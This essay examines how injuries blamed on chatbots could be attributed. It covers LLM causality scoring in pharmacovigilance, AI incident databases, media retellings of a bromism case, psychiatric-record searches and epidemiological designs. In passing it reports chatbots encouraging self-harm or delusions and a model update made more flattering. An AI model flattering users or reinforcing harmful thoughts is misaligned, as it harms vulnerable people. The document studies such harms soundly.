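Drug regulators receive far more reports than experts can assess in detail. The US Food and Drug Administration alone received more than two million in 2025, so researchers have tried using language models to answer the Naranjo questions. The 2026 results are mixed and show where an automated assessment of chatbot injuries would probably go wrong.

*Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* found that its best medical model agreed with human assessors on the final category in 63.3% of reports. Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, compared OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with expert assessments of 723 reports and found that its category matched the experts' in 45.0%. Timing caused the most trouble. The experts gave question 2 a score of zero in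 99% of reports because the treatment dates were missing, while GPT-5.2 often inferred from the context that the event had come after the drug and awarded two points. In a chatbot case, the same inference would count as evidence against the chatbot even though no dates showed that the conversation came before the injury.

Agreement rose to 72.0% when the researchers adjusted the model's temperature separately for each case. Temperature controls how random the model's word choices are. But they chose each setting by how well the result matched the experts' assessment, and no single temperature worked better across cases in general. A regulator without an expert assessment to compare against shouldn't expect the same improvement.

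*Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) divided the work among four AI agents. One searched the medical literature, one checked drug labels, one looked for objective evidence, and one assessed the case as a whole. A junior human assessor then used their output to assign the scores. The final category matched the experts' for 79.4% of 1,562 drug-event pairs (kappa 0.587). The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, and newer models may do better.

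That agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Agreement was perfect on questions 4 and 6 to 9, but only because every answer scored zero. One report supplied 371 of the 1,562 pairs. A junior assessor also drafted the reference scores, which a senior expert then reviewed. If the same junior assessor produced the AI-assisted scores, the two sets were not independent. Agreement was again weakest on question 5, where kappa was only 0.269, although the two scores matched for 85.4% of the pairs. Where they differed, the AI-assisted score was usually lower, meaning that alternative causes received more weight.

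Lopez and colleagues instructed the agent responsible for objective evidence to classify every psychiatric disorder as a subjective symptom, a choice that would matter a great deal for chatbot injuries. Applying that rule to question 10 would remove a point from the San Francisco case, even though hospital doctors had observed the psychosis directly. The lenient score would fall from 5 to 4, changing the rating from "probable" to "possible".

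Automation might still help sort large numbers of reports, find dates in a long transcript or list the alternative causes a doctor should check. A person should make the final judgement, and no one should rely solely on a company's own model to determine whether its chatbot injured someone.

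## Incident databases and news reports

Most alleged chatbot injuries are never scored on a causality scale. The public hears about them from news reports, and some then enter an incident database, a public collection of reported AI harms. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, maintained by the Responsible AI Collaborative, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the first and 9,218 in the second. An entry in either database shows that somebody published an allegation, and whether it shows anything more depends on how the database builds its entries.

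### The AI Incident Database

Anyone can submit a report to the database, which had received 5,866 submissions when Mengesha and colleagues wrote. Of these, 934 were anonymous and the rest came from 123 named contributors. Most submissions were news articles, with some academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. Most contributors had read about an incident and passed the article on.

Human editors decide what goes into the AI Incident Database. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system "is implicated". The editor needs a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a harm and at least one source that supports the essentials. A chatbot's wrong answer normally isn't an incident if nobody relied on it, so the story has to include the person acting on the answer.

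The causal test is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. This is close to the fifth link, but editors apply it to the published account. If an article states that a man ate bromide because ChatGPT told him to, the case passes, because in that account the poisoning would not have happened without ChatGPT. According to the guide, the database records allegations and "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim".

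Editors avoid duplicates by keeping reports separate from incidents. They file a second article about the same event, or a later lawsuit or regulator's response, under the existing incident number.

Journalists and incident database editors write "reportedly" or "allegedly" when a fact is disputed or depends on a source. They drop the qualifier when a company has admitted the event or a court has made a formal finding, but they keep it after a settlement without an admission. The qualifier therefore means that nobody with authority has settled the point. It doesn't indicate how strong the evidence is, because it can appear both in a case with a complete transcript and in one that rests on a single patient's memory.

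The AI Incident Database lists the bromism case as *Incident 1166*. Its title, which begins "ChatGPT Reportedly Suggests Sodium Bromide as Chloride Substitute", is reasonably careful. The description adds that ChatGPT allegedly made the suggestion "without safety warnings", but nobody in the case report alleges this. The man's doctors never reported whether he saw a warning. The health warning was missing from the answer they got when they asked ChatGPT themselves.

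The incident's date is the day the case report came out, which the guide allows when editors can't establish the real date. A note explains this and puts the hospital stay in 2024. The case report's main text gives no year, so an investigator who wanted to use 2024 to narrow down the version of ChatGPT would have to check the year with the doctors.

The database lists five reports under the incident number, but they shouldn't be counted as five independent sources, since one is the case report and the other four are news articles. An automatic label on the page also gives "AI" as the main cause of the risk, which is a stronger claim than the editors make in their own words. The case report appears first in the list, with most of its text, so readers can check the summary against it within minutes.

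### The OECD monitor

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an almost entirely automated process. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini discards groups that look irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated events. The models then classify the articles one by one, and each group gets the most common label among its articles. A third OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary from three articles, chosen by how highly their outlets rank in their own countries. The OECD states that it doesn't independently verify the news it collects.

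OpenAI's models therefore help determine whether a story about ChatGPT counts as an incident, though the entries below show no sign of leniency. The vote also treats articles as independent, which is a bigger concern because three outlets that rewrite the same story will outvote one that checked it.

The OECD's definition of an AI incident requires only that an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" a harm, and "indirectly" is broad. OECD's *ChatGPT's Misleading Medical Advice Delays Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) concerns a 37-year-old Irish man who asked ChatGPT about a sore throat and learned months later that he had late-stage cancer of the oesophagus. The summary states as fact that ChatGPT's reassurance led him to put off seeing a doctor, and the explanation classes the delay as "indirect harm to health". Attribution would also require some idea of when he would otherwise have seen a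 doctor and whether the cancer was already advanced when he first asked ChatGPT.

Another entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Dangerous Medical Misinformation* (2026), summarises studies in which chatbots gave inaccurate medical advice. Its explanation states that their use "has directly led to harm", but the entry describes no injured person or conversation, so an investigator can't check any of the five links. The AI Incident Database would normally file such a study as an "issue", its term for a hazard with no qualifying event.

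The monitor's method of merging duplicates can combine separate events or split one event into several. For each new event, the software finds the ten existing summaries with the most similar wording and uses o3-mini to check whether any of them match. Articles can join an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to become separate events. A death that leads to a lawsuit can stay in the news for years, so it may appear as several entries.

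OECD's *ChatGPT Implicated in Multiple Fatal Incidents* (2026) makes the opposite error. It combines three events in one entry, so anyone counting entries would count them as one: a Californian student's fatal overdose, a woman's poisoning of two men in South Korea, and a shooting in Florida. The overdose raises the question of whether drug advice led the student to harm themselves, whereas in the other two events somebody allegedly used ChatGPT to help harm other people. The entry's explanation calls the AI's role "pivotal" but discusses only the poisoning.

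### CSET's direct-link test

Hoffmann and Frase (2023) propose a stricter definition in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Their framework can be applied to any collection of incidents. It has four elements: (1) an entity that experiences, or could reasonably have experienced, (2) a harm that can be (3) "directly linked" to the behaviour of (4) an AI system.

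A direct link requires a clear chain of events, and the presence of AI isn't enough. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had not applied its brakes after a maintenance check. Hoffmann and Frase don't count this as an AI harm, although the train ran on AI. They do count the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona, because the car's software was slow to recognise someone crossing away from a crosswalk.

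The AI need not be the only cause, but the harm must be one that would not have occurred if the system had "not been involved or behaved in a different way". Those two comparisons can give different results. Suppose the man with bromism would have found sodium bromide on a website anyway, but would not have taken it if ChatGPT had warned him that it was poisonous. The conversation would fail the fifth link because he would have been poisoned without the chatbot. The case would still pass CSET's test, and might interest a court, because a better answer would have prevented the poisoning.

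| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | CSET framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Submitted reports, mostly news | Automatic news feed | Any incident collection |
| Who classifies | Human editors | Language models | Human annotators, when CSET applies it |
| Causal link required | Harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI | AI "directly or indirectly leads to" harm | Clear chain of events, and no harm without the AI's behaviour |
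| Checks on the original facts | None of its own | None of its own | None beyond the reports |

When CSET applies its framework to the AI Incident Database, two annotators classify each incident independently and colleagues review the result, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*. This process should catch careless reading, but it can't reveal what a chatbot wrote because both annotators work from the same published reports.

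The framework also handles physical injury better than psychiatric injury. It separates tangible harm, which a third party can observe and verify, from intangible harm, which includes psychological harm. CSET's annotators disagreed more often about whether intangible harm had occurred. The version CSET built for the AI Incident Database has no separate category for psychological harm, so it suits the bromism case much better than the San Francisco case.

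There was still no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Two databases can therefore have different totals for the same year without either containing an error.

### The evidence in 71 news articles

Both databases depend heavily on journalism, so the evidence journalists have matters. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026), a review in *JMIR Mental Health*, examined 71 articles about 36 cases in which a person's mental health reportedly deteriorated in connection with chatbot use. The researchers searched Google News, screened the first 100 results for each query, and kept articles published between September 2025 and January 2026. Two people coded each article, but the researchers didn't try to verify the cases.

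Of the 61 articles with a recorded main type of evidence, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, eight on family testimony, seven on a lawsuit or complaint, and four on a combination of sources. Only one relied mainly on police or medical documents. "Alleged" was the most common causal word, in 33 of the 61, followed by "contributed to" in 14 and "caused" in five.

More than half of the articles included some of the chatbot's words, which could help establish the second link. But the figures count articles, so a death covered by ten outlets can appear ten times. A "chat log" in an article may also be just a few lines that the family's lawyers chose for a legal complaint. Of the 45 articles coded for legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit.

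The causal words in these articles don't match the strength of the evidence. Only one of the 34 articles with chat logs used "caused", compared with two of the eight that relied on family testimony. These numbers are small, and newspapers may use "alleged" more to avoid being sued than to reflect their view of the evidence. Still, readers can't tell from the verb how much evidence the journalist had seen.

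The articles give the fifth link the least attention. Only four of the 71 explicitly mentioned an alternative explanation, and in 38 the person's psychiatric history was unreported or unknown. Reporters may have had good reasons to omit such details, including the family's privacy, but the articles provide almost no information for assessing confounders.

News selection also affects the pattern of reported injuries. Among the articles with a known age and severity, 19 of the 21 about minors involved a death, compared with 17 of the 35 about adults. A teenager who struggles for a while and then recovers rarely makes the news, so this difference doesn't show that chatbots are deadlier for teenagers. The review cautions against reading its percentages as risks, but its conclusion describes severe psychiatric outcomes as apparently rare. A collection of news articles can't support that claim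 either.

### The bromism case, retold

The case report's title, *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, describes AI as an influence on the poisoning. According to the report, the man had read on ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride, though probably for purposes such as cleaning. News outlets and blogs soon retold the story. Their articles appear here only to show how the wording changed, and none is evidence of what ChatGPT wrote.

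The most common change was to present something the man had read as advice he had received. Gizmodo's *Man Follows Diet Advice From ChatGPT, Ends Up With Psychosis* (2025) says he took bromide "on ChatGPT's recommendation". The word "reportedly" in that sentence qualifies the poisoning, which a blood test had confirmed, rather than the recommendation. Gulf News' *60-year-old follows ChatGPT salt diet tips, ends up hospitalised for 3 weeks* states that the AI "recommended sodium bromide" and that he "followed the advice". BMJ's *ChatGPT is not your doctor dietitian or therapist* (2025), a blog post from a medical publisher, says he asked for a substitute for sodium chloride and "received a recommendation". The Guardian's article was more careful, opening with a man who developed a rare condition "following an interaction with the chatbot", which is about as much as the case report supports.

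According to Futurism's *Bro Moment*, the man told his doctors that he had asked ChatGPT for a good alternative to sodium chloride, and that it advised him sodium bromide could be an effective one. The case report contains neither his question nor any claim that the chatbot called bromide effective. Because Futurism presents this as the man's own account, a reader could easily mistake it for testimony.

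Newser's *Maybe Don't Use ChatGPT for Health Advice* (2025) reports that when the doctors made a similar request, they were told "chloride can be swapped with bromide," though likely for cleaning. The case report gives those words as the man's recollection. Newser's version makes a half-remembered sentence look like a response the doctors saw themselves.

Gulf News made a different mistake, reporting that "other users" who asked for a salt substitute had received the same recommendation. Those users were the doctors who reported the case. They ran one test, in which, by their own account, they asked what chloride can be replaced with. According to the BMJ blog post, the clinicians repeated the man's query and ChatGPT suggested bromide "again", but nobody knows what he asked or what ChatGPT told him.

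A caveat in an article can have little effect. Fox 10 Phoenix's *ChatGPT dietary advice sends man to hospital with dangerous chemical poisoning* quotes the doctors' statement about the missing conversation log, but its headline already presents ChatGPT's advice as the cause.

Errors like these can enter a database without anyone noticing. The OECD monitor bases each summary on three news articles, and its published method includes no step in which the software checks the medical journal. If all three articles use the word "recommended", the summary probably will too.

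### Why the counts mislead

Suppose an incident database has three times as many chatbot injuries this year as last year. Mengesha and colleagues point out that such a count mixes three things: how likely people are to report a harm, how much people use the systems (exposure), and how often use leads to harm. If every record describes a real harm, then

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms recorded

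If chatbot use triples, harm per use halves, and journalists become twice as likely to cover a case, the number of reported incidents triples (3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3), even though each use is safer.

Incident databases probably record only a small share of chatbot harms. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise the AI's part in it, make a record and disclose it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition. If half of the remaining harms were lost at each of these six steps, only one in 64 would appear. The bromism case was included because the man mentioned ChatGPT to doctors who wrote papers. A patient who was too embarrassed to mention it would have left an unexplained poisoning in the hospital's records and nothing in either database. Dramatic cases with English-speaking victims are the most likely to be included.

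Mengesha and colleagues tested how far the databases could be used to count conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. They used a language model to find matching entries in the AI Incident Database and estimate how many instances each one described.

It found two entries for 2024, both individual suicides, with a harm count of 2. It found 12 entries for 2025, with a harm count between 10,014 and 110,025.

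Six of the 12 entries described individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three described safety tests. The other three were composite narratives, which combine many instances or describe a general pattern. One was a warning from the American Psychological Association, another reported OpenAI's figures on how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and the third was an assessment of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. The last two produced almost the whole increase. OpenAI's figures don't measure how many replies were bad or how many users were injured.

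The OECD monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed composite narratives and duplicates by hand, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, with a harm count of four. The raw count for 2025 would have overstated the number of cases by a factor of about 25.

To get a better estimate, Mengesha and colleagues rank the available evidence in four tiers:

1. Direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as official crash filings for vehicles.
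2. An estimate built from several partial sources.
3. A plausible range supplied by experts.
4. No estimate, if the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree.

The researchers estimate harm and exposure separately, and their confidence in the result is no higher than their confidence in the weaker estimate. For self-harm, they had to use the second tier. They estimate that there were about 4 million exposed conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, of which 2.4 million and 4 million had a bad response. The rate of bad responses therefore fell from 60% to about 33%. They call this pattern "mitigating", meaning that more people are exposed but each exposure is less harmful, and they rate their confidence as medium. When they simulated the uncertainty in their estimates, 58.6% of the results were mitigating, 9.8% were "escalating", and 31.6% were too close to classify.

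The fall in the rate depends on OpenAI's tests of its own models on difficult conversations. Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of bad responses by multiplying their exposure estimate by a failure rate derived from those tests, then divided by exposure again. The result is OpenAI's failure rate, averaged over the year and applied to every company's chatbots, so any error in the tests carries over to it. The 4 million conversations were counted by what the chatbots wrote, and most may not have led to an injury.

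A database count gives a lower bound on harm when the recorded events certainly happened, as with car crashes, because the true total can't be smaller than what has been recorded. For injuries attributed to a chatbot conversation, the count could be too high, because some of the recorded attributions may be wrong. A database with 100 allegations could contain 100 real injuries even if a chatbot helped to cause far fewer of them.

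The databases' publishers are fairly careful about interpreting their data. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against presenting incident counts as safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* analyses the monitor's data as patterns of media coverage, which the data measure most directly.

### The case for collecting unproven reports

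A database that included only proven cases would be useless for finding new kinds of harm, because the first report of a new problem usually has weak evidence. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concludes that uncertainty about things like cause and the extent of harm is unavoidable, and that editors should plan for it. Somebody has to notice a problem before anyone can estimate how common it is, and Mengesha and colleagues concede that their own method won't identify new ways AI causes harm.

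The database's editors link the bromism case to another incident, a report of harm to health in Hyderabad after the use of medical advice said to come from ChatGPT. That entry's title contains the words "alleged", "reported" and "purported", so the editors assert very little. The two entries can still serve as a signal, because a poison specialist who reads both has a reason to ask the next patient about chatbots.

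Drug-safety systems also accept reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers without proof that the drug was responsible, so it would be unfair to dismiss an incident database for doing the same. The important difference is the information that comes with each report. A valid drug-safety report normally needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. The form also has separate fields for the dose, start and stop dates, other medicines, test results, and the outcome of any dechallenge or rechallenge.

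Many of those fields stay empty. In the reports that Heckmann and colleagues studied, experts nearly always lacked the treatment dates. But an assessor can see from an empty field what is missing, and the regulator or manufacturer can ask the reporter for it.

The AI Incident Database also has structured fields for the developer, the deployer, the harmed party, the system and the date. These make it easier to find similar cases, but none is designed to record who saw the conversation, which version of the model produced it or what else could have caused the injury. Asking the person who submitted the report would seldom help, because they usually know only what was in the article. The OECD monitor has no submitters to ask, although the OECD is developing a way for people to report incidents directly. The Human Line Project got its accounts from users and their relatives, but gave researchers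 no way to contact them.

Editors could add a field for the basis of the claim about what the chatbot wrote, such as a full transcript, excerpts in a legal complaint, a relative's account or the user's memory. They could usually fill it in from the reports they already have. For the bromism case, it would read "user's memory, reported by doctors", which is more informative than "reportedly".

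## Health records, company figures and background rates

Incident databases record only events that reportedly involved AI. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, so many would fall ill soon after a conversation even if chatbots had no effect on health. An injury's background rate is how often it occurs in a population, whether or not the suspected cause is present. Without that rate, nobody can tell whether the number of reported cases is higher than chance would produce.

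### How many cases coincidence would produce

OpenAI announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. Suppose that 25 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year, and that chatbots do nothing to change this:

900,000,000 × 25 ÷ 100,000 = 225,000

About 225,000 users a year, or roughly 4,300 a week, would then have a first episode anyway. Each of them would have used ChatGPT in the week they fell ill, unless the illness changed their habits. By December 2026 ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. That would raise the yearly figure to 300,000.

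The assumed rate is close to the published one. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, pooled the available studies and estimated 26.6 first episodes per 100,000 person-years, with a 95% interval from 22.0 to 31.7. A person-year is one person followed for one year. For 900 million users, that means about 239,000 first episodes a year, with a range of 198,000 to 285,000.

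Age, sex and place change the result far more than that interval suggests. Jongsma, Gayer-Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Treated Incidence of Psychotic Disorders in the Multinational EU-GEI Study*, counted first episodes in 17 areas of six countries, five of them European. Morgan, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Epidemiology of Untreated Psychoses in 3 Diverse Settings in the Global South*, did similar work in India, Nigeria and Trinidad. The last column of the table shows what each rate would imply if it applied to all 900 million users.

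| Population | First episodes per 100,000 person-years | Expected per year among 900 million |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 areas | 21.4 | 193,000 |
| Men aged 18 to 24, all areas | 61.0 | 549,000 |
| Women aged 18 to 24, all areas | 27.0 | 243,000 |
| Santiago, Spain | 6.3 | 57,000 |
| Southeast London | 61.4 | 553,000 |
| Kancheepuram, India | 20.7 | 186,000 |
| Ibadan, Nigeria | 14.4 | 130,000 |
| Northern Trinidad | 59.1 | 532,000 |

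A proper forecast would split the users by age, sex and country, apply the right rate to each group and add up the results, which no single row does. The total should be higher than the pooled rate implies if ChatGPT's users are younger than the general population, and lower if many live in places like Ibadan.

The number of cases researchers find also depends on where they look. In Kancheepuram, Morgan and colleagues found only 16% of their cases through mental health services and the rest through people in the community, so a search of hospital records there would have missed most of them. In the 2019 review, rates of some disorders were much higher in studies that used population registers than in studies that counted people arriving at a clinic.

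These rates also exclude some of the kinds of patients described in published chatbot cases. The European and Brazilian study covered ages 18 to 64 and excluded psychosis caused by acute intoxication or a physical illness. It would not have counted the 13-year-old girl with mania or the man with bromism, and probably not the man in London. The background rate for everything a newspaper might call "AI psychosis" is therefore higher than 25 per 100,000.

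Most of the 225,000 would have asked ChatGPT about things like recipes and homework, so it is fairer to compare the San Francisco case with people who had long, emotional conversations shortly before they became ill. If 1% of users were having such conversations, and they were no more prone to psychosis than anyone else, 2,250 such cases would still occur each year by coincidence. The 1% is invented, but the result is many times the number of published case reports.

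### The Danish search

Hospital records avoid some of the selection in news reports, because clinicians write notes on every patient. In 2026 the Danish researchers Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard published a search of psychiatric records from the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. The search covered 10.7 million notes on all 53,974 patients who had contact with the region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025.

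The researchers searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings suggested by ChatGPT. They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers independently read the notes, decided whether each was compatible with harm to the patient's mental health, and discussed their disagreements. They judged that 38 patients had notes compatible with harm. The main problem was delusions in 11 of them, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, and eating disorders in five. The other categories had fewer than five patients each, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from giving exact numbers or describing any case. They also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as for company or to learn about their illness.

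"Compatible with harm" is a loose standard. A patient met it if a chatbot was the object of a delusion, even if no conversation had encouraged the delusion, or if the patient had asked a chatbot about suicide methods, whatever it answered. The notes usually support the first link, that a conversation took place. They provide much weaker support for the second, and no evidence of what would have happened without the chatbot. The researchers themselves write that the notes are by no means evidence of a causal effect. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) nevertheless states in its summary that chatbot use "has directly led to" worsening illness.

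In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard went further than the paper, arguing that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That may be sensible clinical advice, since a doctor can recommend caution before anyone has proved a cause. But saying that chatbots are risky for these patients is different from saying that they made these 38 people ill.

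The notes almost certainly miss a great deal. Nobody systematically asked the patients about chatbots, and the search would have missed a note that mentioned only "AI", Gemini or Character.AI. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys that found between 24% and 48.7% of people use chatbots for their mental health. Even if only one in 20 of the Danish patients had used a chatbot for any purpose, that would be about 2,700 people, but the notes mention chatbots for only 126. Some patients mention the chatbot but not what they told it. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' chatbot use, describes this gap as missing clinical evidence. The notes also exclude people who never reached a psychiatric service.

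Mentions of chatbots became more frequent during the study. This may be because more patients were using them, more were coming to harm, or staff had read about the subject and started asking about it.

### A larger study from Tennessee

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched four times as many patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They started with 215,712 people who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026, looked for AI-related words in their notes, and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. That left 73 patients, whom two raters sorted into three groups:

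- 28 had used a chatbot in a way that appeared to worsen their psychosis, which the researchers call "AI psychosis".
- 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.
- 17 had used a chatbot for something neutral, such as finding recipes.

The patients with delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use are the most instructive for attribution. People have long built new technology into their delusions, and these patients apparently did so without a chatbot conversation prompting them. A delusion about ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT helped cause it. Some of these patients may have used a chatbot without it being recorded, since clinical notes are often incomplete.

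The 28 in the first group amount to 0.013% of the patients. The Danish share was 0.07% for all kinds of harm but 0.02% for delusions alone (11 patients), so the two hospital systems recorded the problem at fairly similar rates. Both rates are based on what clinicians wrote down, and neither is an estimate of how often chatbots harm patients.

Of the 28 patients, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 neutral users. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of psychosis may be especially vulnerable. That is plausible, but clinicians also take a fuller history during a first episode, so they may be more likely to learn about the chatbot. The raters judged that the chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases and had amplified existing symptoms in 18.

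The researchers also note that 24 of the 28 cases were documented after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. But the months after the release make up about 57% of the study period, and chatbot use was growing throughout, so most of the cases would have fallen in those months even if the model had no effect. South London and Maudsley, a mental health trust, has approved a similar search of its records, including a review of patients with psychosis.

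### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI can see conversations that doctors never learn about. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of users, and 0.01% of messages, show "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania". Its chief executive had recently announced 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% was about 560,000 people a week.

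The estimate counts signs in what people typed. It includes people who had been ill for years before they opened an account, and conversations in which ChatGPT's answers were faultless. It doesn't record whether anyone got worse, went to hospital or would have been well without the chatbot. Someone who is manic for a month can appear in four weekly counts, so multiplying the weekly number by 52 would not give the number of people affected in a year.

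Some of the people flagged may not have been ill. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate false positives to find enough of the real cases. When a condition is this rare, even a small error rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. As an invented example, suppose that 200 of every million users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the software catches 160 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.054% of everyone else, that adds 540 people. The total is 700 in a million, which matches the 0.07% estimate, but more than three quarters of the flags are wrong. OpenAI has not published the real inputs on that page. The true number could also be higher than the estimate if the software misses many people who write about their delusions in an ordinary tone.

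At a background rate of 25 per 100,000 a year, about 0.0005% of people have a first episode in any one week, and OpenAI's figure of 0.07% is roughly 146 times as high. This ratio doesn't show whether ChatGPT causes psychosis, because OpenAI's figure counts people who show possible signs during a week, while the background rate counts people who become ill for the first time.

Bergson and colleagues similarly write that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's figures. Their percentage is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, whereas OpenAI's are shares of one week's users and of messages. The similarity is a coincidence, as is the closer match between the Danish 0.07% and OpenAI's 0.07%.

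OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially and that later ones might not be comparable. A newer figure would still be useful, because the company has since changed its models and added several hundred million users. Diel and colleagues in August 2026 and Bergson and colleagues in October still relied on the 2025 estimates. Diel and colleagues say nobody has independently verified them.

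### Observed and expected cases

To establish general causation, researchers need to know whether people exposed to chatbots become ill more often than they otherwise would. Vaccine safety teams face the same problem when they vaccinate millions of people in a few months, some of whom would have had a stroke or a seizure that month anyway. They compare the number of cases observed after vaccination with the number expected from the background rate:

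expected cases = people exposed × years each is followed × background rate

Suppose that 10 million people start using a chatbot for more than two hours a day, and researchers follow each of them for three months. That is 2.5 million person-years, so at a background rate of 25 per 100,000 person-years, the researchers should expect 625 first episodes. If they find 900 in health records, the ratio of observed to expected cases is 1.44. Chance alone would rarely produce a count above about 675, so something else is causing the excess.

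The chatbot might not be the cause of the excess. If the heavy users are mostly young men in large cities, their background rate could easily be 36 per 100,000, in which case the expected number would be 900 and the whole excess would disappear. Researchers would have to match the background rate to the users' age, sex and country, and ideally to their earlier mental health, since lonely or anxious people may be more likely to talk to a chatbot for hours.

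The observed cases also need to come from records that capture nearly everyone who falls ill. Morrin and colleagues analysed accounts from the support group, including 102 with delusions. Comparing these 102 with 225,000 expected cases would seem to show that chatbots prevent psychosis, but the count is low because few people fill in the group's form.

A vaccination has a date, a batch number and usually an entry in a register. For chatbots, the company holds the equivalent record of when each account was active, for how long, and with which model, though it may know the user's age and country only roughly. Hospitals, insurers and national registers hold the diagnoses. Comparing diagnoses with chatbot use requires data from both sides, unless patients supply their own usage data. Privacy law prevented the Danish researchers from sharing even their hospital data.

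A simpler approach would be to check whether psychosis became more common in a whole country after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. This needs no usage data, but it would detect only a very large effect. If 1% of the population used chatbots heavily and heavy use doubled their risk, the national rate would rise by 1%, which is far less than the rate varies between methods of counting cases.

### Heavy and light use by the same person

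The other design compares people with themselves. Researchers study only people who had the injury, divide each person's recent history into periods of heavy and light chatbot use, and check whether injuries began in the heavy periods more often than expected given the length of those periods. Vaccine researchers use a version of this called the self-controlled case series.

Imagine 1,000 people who each had a first psychotic episode during the same year, and who used a chatbot heavily for 10% of that year on average. If heavy use made no difference, about 100 of the episodes should have begun during it. Suppose that 200 did. The rate in heavy periods is then

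(200 ÷ 0.1) ÷ (800 ÷ 0.9) = 2.25

times the rate in light periods. Family history, childhood and personality can't explain this, because they are the same in both periods. Lost sleep, drug use or a bereavement still could, since they come and go, and may well come at the same time as the heavy use.

Reverse causation is a bigger threat. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on how risk develops during chatbot use, lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people among the changes that may precede a marked breakdown. These changes may also be its first symptoms. If 100 of the 200 people had started to become ill in a light period, before their use increased, the count would be 100 in heavy periods and 900 in light ones, and the ratio would be 1.

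So the design depends on dating the first symptom, which is hard. In the European and Brazilian study, the median time from the onset of psychosis to first contact with mental health services was eight weeks, and a quarter of patients took 35 weeks or more. In Kancheepuram the median was over four and a half years. A researcher who used the date of admission would often attribute the illness to something the patient did two months after it began.

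Early symptoms may themselves lead people to use a chatbot more, so researchers can look for changes in use, or in the chatbot, that the patient did not cause. A long outage cuts everybody's use on the same day, whether or not they are becoming ill. An update that makes a model more flattering, like the one OpenAI acknowledged in April 2025, also reaches users regardless of their state of mind. If first episodes rose among heavy users just after such an update and fell after the company withdrew it, early symptoms would be a poor explanation for the pattern. This method would only detect effects that appear fairly quickly.

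This design needs much less data than the first. It requires no figures on healthy users, and patients can supply their usage by exporting their chat histories, so a group of hospitals could run it without a company's help. The chat log study that UCSF and Stanford are planning could collect some of the necessary dates. The design depends mainly on when messages were sent, so researchers could calculate hours of use without reading them. Suicide is difficult to study this way because after a death there is no later period of light use to compare.

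### From a general result to one patient

A sound general result would change the starting point for judging an individual case. In the example with 900 observed and 625 expected cases, if the chatbot caused the excess, 275 of the 900 people would not otherwise have become ill in those three months. An investigator who knew nothing else about one of the 900 would put the chance that the chatbot made the difference at about 31%, which is less than "more likely than not". As in the imagined experiment on bad advice, the risk has to more than double before that chance exceeds 50% in a typical case.

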